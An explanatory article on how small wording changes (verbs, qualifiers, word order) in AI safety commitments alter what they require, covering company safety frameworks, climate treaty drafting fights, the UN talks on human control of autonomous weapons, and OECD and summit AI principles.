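# How small wording changes in AI safety commitments shift what they require

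## How one word changes what a commitment requires

In an AI safety commitment, a company or state binds itself to a practice for preventing serious harm from AI systems, such as testing a model before release or keeping a person in control of a weapon. Governments make these commitments in military directives, statements of principle and treaties. Companies make them in joint pledges, contracts and safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a company tests for and handles catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Examples of these frameworks include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A European Union code of practice requires developers that sign it to maintain a framework, and a California statute requires large developers to publish one.

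Developers also revise their safety frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how the frameworks change between versions, counts twelve developers with a published framework and nine versions of Anthropic's alone. A new version may swap one verb or drop one adjective and look much like the old one, yet allow the company to do something it had previously ruled out.

### Binding force, strength and precision

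A commitment may be called "binding" because breaking it is illegal, because its verb commits the author firmly, or because it describes the required conduct exactly. It can be binding in one of these senses and not in another. For example, a treaty can use the word "shall" and still require almost nothing, and a press release can use "will" in a way that leaves its author no discretion, even though it has no legal force.

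Much of the vocabulary for comparing commitments comes from the study of international agreements. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) proposed three scales in *The Concept of Legalization*. *Obligation* is the degree to which an agreement legally binds its parties. *Precision* is the degree to which its rules unambiguously define the conduct they require, authorize or forbid. *Delegation* is the degree to which third parties, such as courts, have authority to interpret and apply the rules or settle disputes about them. The three can vary independently. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is legally binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to anyone besides the parties. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security and cooperation, expressly had no legal force but was still moderately precise. The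 Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer was binding, but its language was general and often only urged action. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added detailed rules, still without giving much authority to an outside body.

The obligation scale covers both a document's legal status and its wording, and it helps to separate the two for AI commitments. *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (Bodansky, 2016) does this for treaties. It distinguishes whether an instrument is a treaty from whether a particular provision in it creates a legal duty, which the choice of verb usually determines. Precision is also a separate question, since legal norms can be very vague and non-legal ones quite exact.

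Many binding texts require little. The founding articles of the International Monetary Fund oblige members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies. The labor agreement attached to the North American Free Trade Agreement required its parties to "provide for high labor standards", which is a firm duty with hardly any content. Article 7.9 of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty on climate change, puts the words "shall, as appropriate" before a duty to plan for a changing climate. Rajamani, in *The 2015 Paris Agreement*, lists this article among the provisions that create obligations, but also warns that phrases like "as appropriate" leave more room for self-serving interpretation. Such a phrase is a qualifier, which narrows the duty without changing the verb.

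The reverse, a strictly worded commitment with no legal force, is just as common. The United Nations General Assembly has no power to legislate, yet Abbott and colleagues point out that many of its declarations state seemingly unconditional duties. A company that announces "We will not release this model before 1 March" has probably made no enforceable promise, but anyone can check whether it kept its word.

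A precise commitment can still be less strict than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who would normally go 50 miles per hour. A sign telling them to drive slowly may bring them down to 40, but a limit of 55 would not slow them at all. Similarly, an exact numerical threshold that no model is likely to reach would restrain a company less than a vague promise of caution.

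Delegation matters for AI because someone has to decide what a vague word requires. American antitrust law can use a phrase as broad as "conspiracies in restraint of trade" because courts have spent more than a century working out what it covers. Abbott and colleagues observe that most international relations lack such an institution, so the actors a norm governs mostly interpret it themselves. Similarly, a company that promises "appropriate" safeguards in its own policy largely decides for itself what is appropriate, unless the policy or a law gives that decision to someone else.

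An escape clause lets a party set its commitment aside in stated circumstances. Most arms control treaties copy the one in the 1963 test ban, which allows a party to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The party makes that decision alone, which weakens the duty considerably. The European Convention on Human Rights also lets states depart from some of its rules in an emergency, but a court supervises their use of the exception.

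### The obligation ladder

The obligation ladder ranks commitment words by how firmly they bind the author. Zhu uses a four-rung scale for company frameworks. The scale omits "shall", which belongs on the top rung with "must" and "will".

| Rung | Words | Example | What would break the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | must, will, shall, commit to, plain present tense | "We will test every model" | Leaving one model untested |
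| 2 | intend to, aim to, expect to | "We aim to test every model" | Having no such aim |
| 3 | may, could, consider | "We may test every model" | Nothing, or at most a failure to consider it |
| 4 | recommend, encourage | "We encourage the testing of every model" | Nothing that the company does with its own models |

The plain present ranks highest because, in a policy document, a sentence like "We test every model" commits the company to an ongoing practice. This reading is a convention for policies, and a casual reader might well take the sentence as a report of what the company happens to do.

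Zhu's scale only partly applies to treaties. Bodansky explains that in a treaty "shall" generally creates a legal obligation, "should" makes a recommendation and "may" gives permission, while "will" only records the parties' goals, values or expectations. "Will" is therefore weaker in a treaty than in a company's framework, where it marks a firm promise. Zhu's scale does not include "should". A word's effect also depends on the document's legal status, so "shall" in a political declaration creates no legal duty.

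Grammar can also weaken a commitment. Under Article 4.5 of the Paris Agreement, "support shall be provided" to developing countries. "Shall" is as strong as a treaty verb gets, but the sentence doesn't name who must provide the support, and Bodansky reads it as an obligation of the regime as a whole rather than of any individual party. The wording "Each Party shall" puts the duty on every state separately. In a company policy, "models will be tested" likewise leaves open who does the testing.

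### One sentence and six edits

The verb is only one of the places where a commitment can change. Zhu defines a material change as an edit that alters at least one of six things:

- **scope**, the models, risks or activities that the commitment covers
- **trigger**, the event or test result that brings the duty into force (a threshold, where it is a level on a scale)
- **actor**, the person or body that has to do something
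- **strength**, the rung on the obligation ladder
- **disclosure**, what the author will reveal and to whom
- **consequence**, what has to happen once the trigger is met

An invented commitment shows how each of them works. Suppose that a company publishes this sentence:

"We will not release a model that passes threshold T until an outside tester confirms safeguard S, and we will publish the tester's report."

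T might be a score on a test of how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon, and S might be a filter that blocks such help. Each row of the table below shows the original sentence with one edit.

| What changes | Old wording | New wording | What the company may now do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | "release a model" | "release a model to the public" | Sell the model to selected business customers with no outside check |
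| Trigger | "passes threshold T" | "we have found to pass threshold T" | Release a model that nobody has tested against T |
| Actor | "an outside tester" | "a qualified tester" | Have one of its own employees confirm the safeguard |
| Strength | "will not" | "do not intend to" | Change its plans and release the model first |
| Disclosure | "the tester's report" | "a summary of the tester's report" | Keep the more awkward findings out of print |
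| Consequence | "confirms" | "reviews" | Release the model after the review, even if the tester concludes that the safeguard fails |

With all six edits, the sentence reads, "We do not intend to release to the public a model that we have found to pass threshold T until a qualified tester reviews safeguard S, and we will publish a summary of the tester's report." The company can now skip the test against T and release the model to everyone. It can also run the test, have an employee look at a broken filter, and release the model anyway. The sentence still looks like a safety commitment because it mentions a threshold, a tester, a safeguard and a publication.

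Only the edit to strength weakens the verb, so a reader who checked the new version only for places where "will" had become "may" or "aim to" would miss the other five. Zhu decided against tracking verbs alone because changes of scope, actor and consequence made up most of the material changes in the frameworks. Counting every textual edit would have the opposite problem, giving a renumbered heading the same weight as a lost duty.

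The company can narrow the commitment without changing its wording, either by raising T in an appendix or by redefining "release" in a glossary so that a limited preview no longer counts. It can also add a qualifier almost anywhere in the sentence. If it adds "where feasible" after "until", it needs outside confirmation only when it judges that confirmation feasible.

The phrase that introduces a list can determine whether its items are required. "Safeguards including filters, monitoring and access controls" guarantees all three, so removing "monitoring" is a material change. If "such as" replaces "including", the items are only examples, and removing one leaves the underlying duty in place. Zhu adapts this distinction from a canon for reading statutes and applies it to company frameworks. Drafters of corporate policies may not choose between the two phrases so carefully, so the rule is better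 for testing what the text guarantees than for inferring what its author meant.

All of these edits can also be made in reverse to strengthen a commitment, such as by replacing "a qualified tester" with "an outside tester." A single revision can be stricter about who acts but looser about when they must act.

### Two fights over single words

Diplomats have long treated such choices as decisive. On 12 December 2015, the last day of the Paris climate conference, the French presidency presented a text of the agreement as final. Countries had to accept or reject it as written, according to Quartz's *A single word almost wrecked the landmark Paris climate-change agreement*. Article 4.4 of that text said that developed countries "shall continue taking the lead" with absolute emission targets for their whole economies, while developing countries "should" continue to step up their own efforts.

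The United States refused to accept the "shall". Lederman (2015), in *The constitutionally critical, last-minute correction to the Paris climate change accord*, explains that the word would have made the targets a legal obligation, which the American delegates apparently thought needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or of majorities in both houses of Congress. They had no prospect of getting either. With "should", the president could accept the provision alone. John Kerry, then secretary of state, later recalled his reaction: "We cannot do this and we will not do this." The French reportedly warned that reopening the text could bring down the whole deal, because India and other countries also wanted late changes.

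In the end nobody formally reopened it. The conference secretariat read out the new verb as a "technical correction", a procedure some developing countries disliked, according to the Third World Network's *Paris Update No. 17* (2015). The network follows such talks from a developing-country standpoint. The conference adopted the agreement at 7:29 that evening, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (2015).

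Whether the edit weakened the text depends on which earlier version it is compared with. It weakened that Saturday's draft by turning a legal duty into a recommendation. But Kerry maintained that every earlier draft had used different wording, and Lederman relays reports that tired staff had inserted the "shall" by mistake. Bodansky, who attended the conference as an adviser to an American research center, also calls the "shall" an error. On that account, the correction restored what the negotiators had agreed. TWN, citing unnamed sources, says the Americans wanted the law to treat developed and developing countries alike. The two accounts are compatible, because the same edit did both.

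The delegations also debated verbs outside Article 4.4. The European Union wanted each country to have a duty to "implement" its national climate plan. It had given up on "achieve", which would have made countries answerable for the result as well as the effort. The United States thought even "implement" was too close to "achieve". The parties settled on a duty to "pursue" domestic measures "with the aim of achieving the objectives" of the plans. Bodansky does not read this as obliging any individual state to carry out its plan. Article 13.9, as reproduced in UNFCCC's *Editorial corrections to the text of the Paris Agreement (English)*, uses different verbs for different countries in one sentence. Developed countries "shall" report on the support they give to poorer ones, and other countries that give support "should".

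It is much harder to tell whether any of this changed what countries did about their emissions. Bodansky has argued that finding out would require varying an agreement's legal form while holding everything else constant, and empirical studies have given no definitive answer. Breaching a binding duty may do more damage to a state's reputation, but a binding duty may also keep states away or lead them to promise less. The episode does show that governments act as though the verb matters. The United States had a concrete reason to do so, because under its domestic law the verb determined who had the power to approve the agreement.

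Six years later, an early draft of the closing decision at the COP26 conference in Glasgow called on countries to phase out coal faster. A later draft narrowed this to "unabated" coal power, meaning plants that do not capture their carbon emissions. In the closing session on 13 November 2021, India's environment minister proposed replacing "phase out" with "phase down". Several delegations objected but accepted the change to save the deal, and the conference president, Alok Sharma, apologized for how it had come about.

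The Glasgow edit from "phase-out" to "phase-down" changed the endpoint countries were asked to reach, but not how strongly they were asked. A phase-out finishes when no unabated coal power is left, whereas a country that closes a few plants and keeps the rest has phased down. The word "unabated" had already narrowed the scope. Both versions used "calls upon", which Bodansky counts among the non-mandatory phrases, so ministers fought in public over a sentence that would not legally bind any of them.

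### How readers take "must" and "should"

Negotiators and lawyers are trained to notice modal verbs ("must", "should", "may"). There is less evidence about how other people respond to them. In a 2024 experiment by Kuang and Bicchieri, telling people what they should do changed their view of a norm, and their compliance with it, more than a descriptive wording of the same content did. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a sign that the phrasing of an obligation affects behavior.

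The experiment bears on AI commitments only indirectly. It compared "should" with descriptive wording, not "must" with "should" or "will" with "aim to", which are the substitutions that matter on the ladder. It also concerned the reader's duties, while a company's commitment concerns the company's own. A person might find "we aim to" and "we will" equally reassuring even if they would obey "you must" more readily than "you should".

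Hart and colleagues studied a different question, which was how often AI systems use the language of obligation. They counted "must", "should", "ought to", "need to" and the forms of "have to" in human and AI-generated text. Across four collections of writing, human authors used these words about 30 times per 10,000 words on average, and AI models about 16 times. The gap persisted in short stories that both wrote from the same 150 prompts, where the human rate was 25.7, compared with 7.6 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 9.7 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a separate collection of personal advice and moral judgments, all eleven models used these words much less often than the human writers.

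Most of the shortfall was in "should" and "have to", which Hart and colleagues associate with personal and informal obligation. "Must", the strongest word, was partly an exception. Averaged over a collection of narratives and one of questions and answers, AI text contained it more often than human text did (3.4 times per 10,000 words against 2.5), but in the fiction AI text contained it less often. Hart and colleagues suggest that the models have picked up the habits of formal prose, though training that favors measured advice may also contribute.

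It is therefore risky to conclude that a company policy drafted with AI will be weaker. Hart and colleagues did not count "will" or "shall", the usual verbs of firm commitment in company policies and treaties. None of the collections consisted of such documents, and the models are older than those now in use. The researchers also measured only how often the words occur, not whether people feel less obliged by a text that contains fewer of them.

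## Human control, judgment and responsibility in rules for military AI since 2012

Governments have argued more over the nouns in rules for military AI than over the verbs. Nearly all accept that people must keep some role when software helps to select and attack targets. They disagree about whether to call that role judgment, control, involvement or responsibility, and each word requires something different of a person.

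The dispute mostly concerns autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Diplomats at the United Nations call them lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of war, already applies to them. It requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to call off attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain, and to take precautions. The rival phrases are attempts to spell out what people must do to keep an autonomous weapon within that law.

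### What the four phrases require

In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive required weapon designs to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The January 2023 revision replaced "shall" with "will" in the sentence setting out this requirement, but the requirement is still mandatory.

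The sentence requires less than its verb suggests, because it governs how engineers design the weapon and because "appropriate" leaves the level of human judgment open. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, American officials explained that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation, and that judgment over the use of force does not require manual control of the weapon. A commander who decides when, where and why to use the weapon, and against what target, may have exercised enough judgment.

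The directive's main check is a review by senior officials, before development and again before fielding. It does not require a "human in the loop" to approve each attack, though people often describe it that way. Some weapons are exempt from the review, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden missile attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need. The department can also rewrite the directive. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon has the same weakness where it relies on department policy.

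Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in 2013, and many states and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) now favor it. The word "meaningful" rules out token control. Article 36 argued that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, does not really control the attack.

Pakistan distinguished control from judgment at the UN in September 2025, according to Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), a Korean magazine report. Judgment means answering the legal questions of whether the target is lawful, whether civilian harm would be excessive, and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Control is the ability to act on the answers by starting an attack, halting one in progress, or changing its method or target.

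The phrase "human control and involvement" comes from statements about nuclear weapons. Involvement only requires a person to take part in the process, even if that person has no real power over the outcome. "Human responsibility" requires someone to answer for the result.

| Standard | What a person has to do | When | What an inspector could examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate human judgment | Decide whether force is lawful and justified in the circumstances | Mostly before launch | Orders, intelligence, planning records and design reviews |
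| Meaningful human control | Limit the attack and be able to stop or redirect it | Before and, in stricter versions, during the attack | Limits on area and time, tests of the stop function, the time an operator had to decide |
| Human involvement | Take part in the step that the rule names | At that step | Logs of who did what |
| Human responsibility | Answer for the result | Afterward, though the chain of command exists beforehand | The chain of command, inquiries and penalties |

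Armies keep most of these records secret, so outsiders could seldom check any of the four standards while a war was going on.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to search forty square kilometers for two hours and destroy any enemy air-defense radar it detects. The drone mistakes the radar at a civilian weather station for a military one and kills two meteorologists.

If nobody was watching the drone, the commander may still have exercised judgment. She studied the area, knew of no civilian radar there, and set limits on place, time and type of target. Those limits are a form of control, but she could not have stopped this strike, and nobody took part in the decision to hit the weather station. An inquiry can still hold her responsible, and the army will then have met a duty of human responsibility after the fact. It cannot meet a duty of human involvement this way, because that duty requires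 a person to take part in the decision when it is made.

Suppose an operator must approve each strike. Every minute, the software sends him an alert, shows him a red box on a map, and gives him eight seconds to respond. He approves every strike, and the log records each approval. The army has therefore complied with a rule requiring human involvement, even though the operator had no basis for a judgment. A stricter procedure might give him two minutes of video, a map of civilian sites and a working abort button. That would come much closer to meaningful control, but it needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam.

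Asser Institute's *[Op-ed] “AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) describes a real case similar to the unwatched drone, in which a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, Ukraine, about two years earlier. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI identified the targets, and that after a launch his side could expect everything in the selected area to be dead. Someone had chosen the area, but whether that amounted to adequate judgment depends on what the person knew about who was in it. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the institute, argues that current proposals leave a gap in enforcement when human control is absent. This gap also matters for the responsibility standard, because requiring someone to answer for an attack achieves little if no one can be held legally responsible.

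### Two versions of the Political Declaration

In February 2023 the US State Department published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which contained twelve recommended practices. A revised text with ten practices followed in November, and more than forty states had endorsed it by its formal launch that month. The table follows the order of the February text.

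| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal compliance | "effective steps, such as legal reviews" | "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" | Steps no longer have to work, only to suit the circumstances |
| Nuclear weapons | "maintain human control and involvement" | No counterpart | The practice disappears |
| Senior oversight | Officials oversee "all" high-consequence uses | Officials "effectively and appropriately" oversee such uses | Adds a standard of quality and drops "all" |
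| Principles | "adopt, publish, and implement principles" | "adopt and implement these principles" | Fixes the content but drops the duty to publish |
| Care by personnel | "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "appropriate care" | Removes the explicit reference to judgment |
| Unintended bias | "deliberate steps" | "proactive steps" | Little change |
| Auditing | "auditable" methods, data and documentation | "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel" | Adds transparency but makes the auditors insiders |
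| Training | Staff can make "context-informed judgments" | Adds the risk of "automation bias" | Covers the habit of deferring to a machine |
| Defined uses | "explicit, well-defined uses" | The same | None |
| Testing | Monitoring for systems that keep learning | Preserving safety features, "through processes such as monitoring" | Requires the result and makes monitoring an example |
| Shutting down | Systems must have the ability to disengage or deactivate | "appropriate safeguards", "such as" that ability | The off switch becomes an example |
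| Further talks | A recommended practice | One of the closing pledges | Moves from "should" to "will" |

Both versions of the declaration use "should" for every practice, including the one on shutting systems down. "Must" appears only where the text refers to law that already binds states. At the end, endorsing states promise that they "will" implement the measures, so a government that endorsed the declaration and ignored it would break a political promise but not a legal duty.

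The change from "effective" to "appropriate" makes it harder for critics to prove that a military's legal reviews fall short. If the reviews keep approving a system that goes on to make unlawful attacks, they are not effective, even if the military's lawyers thought they were. But the government could more easily defend them as appropriate to what it knew at the time.

Dropping "appropriate levels of human judgment" was a larger change than the nuclear deletion, though it has attracted less notice. The United States had used the phrase in its own directive since 2012. The November declaration still refers to a responsible human chain of command and to training that supports good judgment, but it no longer explicitly recommends that people exercise judgment when they use AI-enabled weapons. Several other edits, notably the one on automation bias, made the text stricter, but the revision weakened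 the passages on human control and judgment.

### The nuclear sentence

An earlier version of the deleted nuclear practice was firmer. In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France told a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they "will maintain human control and involvement" in nuclear decisions. The promise covered "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use the weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to early warning. A president could make the final choice personally and still rely on software that had wrongly reported a missile attack. The 2022 wording would also require human control and involvement in that reporting, if it was critical to the decision.

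The February 2023 declaration turned this promise by three nuclear powers into a recommendation for every state that endorsed it, replacing "will" with "should". The November text omitted the recommendation, which left the 2022 promise in place but meant that no state took on the nuclear practice by endorsing the declaration. The omission made little practical difference to most endorsers, since they had no nuclear weapons, but it removed a ready-made text for other nuclear powers to join.

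The wording returned in September 2024 at the Seoul summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), part of a series of intergovernmental meetings that began in The Hague in 2023. About sixty states, but not China, endorsed the summit's document, which described it as "especially crucial" to maintain human control and involvement and kept the reference to informing and executing decisions. But the sentence did not have a state as its subject or include a verb of obligation.

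Two months later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and, according to the White House, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first time the leaders of the United States and China had jointly taken this position. But the statement was narrower than the earlier wording, because it dropped "involvement" and the actions that inform a decision or carry it out. Read literally, it would allow software to sift all the warning data and recommend a launch, as long as a person made the final choice.

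At the next REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the closing document. The United States and China did not. The document's principles included human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons. As the drone example shows, a state can honor that principle without putting a person in a position to prevent a strike.

### The UN drafts from 2019 to 2026

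The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers through separate protocols. The parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a decision. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. According to one, "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained", because machines cannot be accountable. According to another, the interaction between people and machines "should" ensure lawful use and could take various forms at various stages. The principles therefore use a weaker verb for what people do before and during an attack than for responsibility.

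From 2024 the chair of the expert group, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text", a draft he revised after each round of talks. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the version of 8 November 2024 included a prohibition on using autonomous weapons without context-appropriate human control and judgement. A state that used such a weapon without that control and judgement would have broken the rule even if the attack harmed no civilians.

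The wording was different a year later. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed to ensure" compliance with international law. States "should" provide it through measures that include:

- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessment of legal obligations
- limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
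- a bar on significant changes to the mission by the system without human intervention
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it disables itself

The measures were specific enough to check, but the sentence introducing them only recommended them, while the same draft used "must" for accountability. As in 2019, the firmest language applied to what happens afterward. In *Box V* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed the principle that responsibility cannot pass to machines.

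By July 2026 the draft no longer included a rule that would have limited the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains the difference using the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target while they are aboard but, unlike a tank, it could be civilian again by the time a weapon strikes. The ICRC still considered the July draft a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations and singled out the measures on human judgement and control as essential to keep.

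### "Human judgment and control" becomes "control and human judgment"

The expert group held its last session in Geneva from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The chair had suggested changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". "Human" naturally describes both nouns in the old order but only "judgment" in the new one, which leaves room for a machine to exercise the control. Hankyoreh 21 reports that Portugal and Pakistan objected on this ground. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the session, Bonnie Docherty also urged states to link "human" to both words.

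Supporters of the new word order disagreed about what it meant. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Greece could accept it because the rest of the paragraph made clear that humans exercised the control. The United Kingdom welcomed it because it saw human mechanisms as only one part of the controls that lawful use may require. A limit built into software, for example, would be a non-human control.

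States that prefer "judgment" have a serious practical argument, which Singapore raised against a proposal that people should be able to give effect to their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". An air-defense system may have seconds to intercept an incoming missile, too little time for a person to assess the threat and intervene. Navies have used automatic guns for this purpose since the 1980s. If "control" means continuous control of the weapon, requiring it would rule out systems that many states already rely on to protect their crews. Israel argued that joining "judgment" and "control" under one adjective invites that reading, though it accepted that others were possible. In its view, people could exercise judgment through design, planning and the decision to activate a weapon, without constantly supervising it.

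The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) replied that international humanitarian law does not necessarily require people to control the weapon directly, but does require them to control its *effects* in the circumstances of a particular attack. A ship's crew can do this by switching on its gun only under threat, limiting it to fast objects approaching the ship, and keeping the ability to turn it off. The ICRC also noted that the draft set no maximum area or duration, and that some of its measures required only that users "can" take a step.

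This reply largely answers the air-defense objection by counting limits set before an attack as control, which brings control close to what Israel calls judgment. The remaining disagreement is whether those limits are compulsory. The ICRC insisted that every measure was required, even if the details varied. Canada did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" risked turning essential safeguards into options. A government could accept the phrase "human control" and still refuse any particular limit. Russia took roughly this position a week later, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate called human control important for compliance with IHL and said states should decide its forms and methods for themselves.

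Delegations also disagreed about the verbs. One paragraph of the rolling text had provided that states "shall refrain" from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. In a United Nations transcript of the session on 3 September, the chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. He therefore removed the paragraph and left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil said they regretted its removal.

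"Must" remained in other paragraphs, but Turkey put its interpretation on the record before the group adopted its report. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey understood "must" to reflect existing obligations, which applied to each state only to the extent that they already bound it. It also understood "control and human judgment" to create no new legal standard and to require no constant direct control. On that interpretation, a state could accept "must", the strongest of the verbs, without taking on new obligations.

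### What the final report kept

The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September. According to the chair's later summary, the report used the new word order, requiring control and human judgment to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict".

Much of the surrounding text had been deleted. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists deleted references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The organization attributes the weakening to some states, including Russia and the United States. Hankyoreh 21, which compared the report with the June draft, found that the limit on the number of attacks and the rule against changing targets or missions without human action or approval were also gone. With those two provisions,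 an inspector could have tested some of what "control" required.

The June draft had also prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects the user could not anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Israel objected that IHL calls for a reasonable assessment of expected harm based on the information available, and does not make lawful use depend on foreseeing the weapon's own effects. The United States thought the clause redundant because another paragraph already required lawful use. Austria could not understand the late objections to a clause that had long been in the draft and, in its view, fully reflected existing law. Even if the United States is right about the law, the deletion removed practical guidance, because a general duty to obey IHL does not specify that commanders must check whether they can anticipate and limit an autonomous weapon's effects before launching it.

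One of the September edits may have widened the text. Earlier drafts defined an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and other technology, while the final report refers to components "operating together". The chair considered the meaning the same, but Aurel Sari disputes this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, separate software confirm it, and the nearest weapon fire. These parts operate together even though nobody built them as a single system, so the new definition could cover networks that the old one missed. If so, the final report applies to more technology, even though it requires less of the people who use it.

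### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what the expert group should do next. A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account of the closed-door bargaining.

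Successive drafts weakened the proposal. By Thursday evening, the draft listed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". Friday's draft used the term "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. Later versions described an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

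The final mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A protocol would have bound the states that joined it, whereas an instrument may be a treaty, a declaration or a set of guidelines. Negotiating means bargaining toward an agreement that governments intend to adopt, while experts can elaborate a text without any government having accepted that it is negotiating. The final mandate also dropped the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", so it does not require the instrument to forbid anything or to define human control.

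JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and that states put off choosing between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is done. At the conference, the United States favored voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing IHL governs the technology. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

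The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward", given that the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". The group now has an instrument to write and two years to write it, which supports the Swiss view. But its text will need consensus, so the states that would not accept "negotiate" can still block it.

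## Government AI principles and the first AI treaty since 2019

Governments have agreed more easily on civilian AI than on weapons, partly because most of what they have signed is not legally binding. The main exception is a treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024. Across its public drafts, negotiators kept the word "shall" but narrowed several of the duties attached to it.

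### The OECD principles

In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, according to Interoperable Europe's *OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it a month later. The recommendation, which has no legal force, contains ten principles, five on how people should build and use AI and five on what governments should do to support this.

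In these principles, the usual verb is "should" and the usual subject is "AI actors", meaning everyone who plays an active part in an AI system's life, from its developer to an organization that only operates it. Because the term is so broad, it is hard to hold any one actor responsible for a duty. If a hospital buys diagnostic software that misreads scans, the developer and the hospital are both AI actors, and each can argue that the other should have caught the fault.

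The OECD has revised its AI principles twice. In November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system, which determines which systems the rest of the text covers. The Council of Europe then drew on this definition for its treaty, according to the treaty's explanatory report (2024), so an edit to a non-binding document helped determine what a binding treaty covers.

In May 2024 the OECD revised its AI principles. The 2019 text gave "capacity for human determination" as an example of a safeguard. The *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) changed the example to "capacity for human agency and oversight" and extended the safeguards to uses outside a system's intended purpose and to misuse, whether intentional or not. The older text had mentioned misuse only in its principle on robustness, security and safety. The OECD also recommended mechanisms to override,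 repair or shut down systems that threaten undue harm. This addition matters most for safety, but it applies only "as appropriate" and does not specify who should build the mechanisms. The revision widened the scope of the principles without changing their level of obligation.

### Four summits, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union adopted the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on the safety of the most capable AI models. The governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and affirmed that developers of such models have "a particularly strong responsibility" for their safety. They used milder language about conduct: they "resolve" to work together and "encourage" developers to be open about their plans to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. "Encourage" is the weakest level of commitment, so a developer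 that kept its plans secret would not have violated the declaration.

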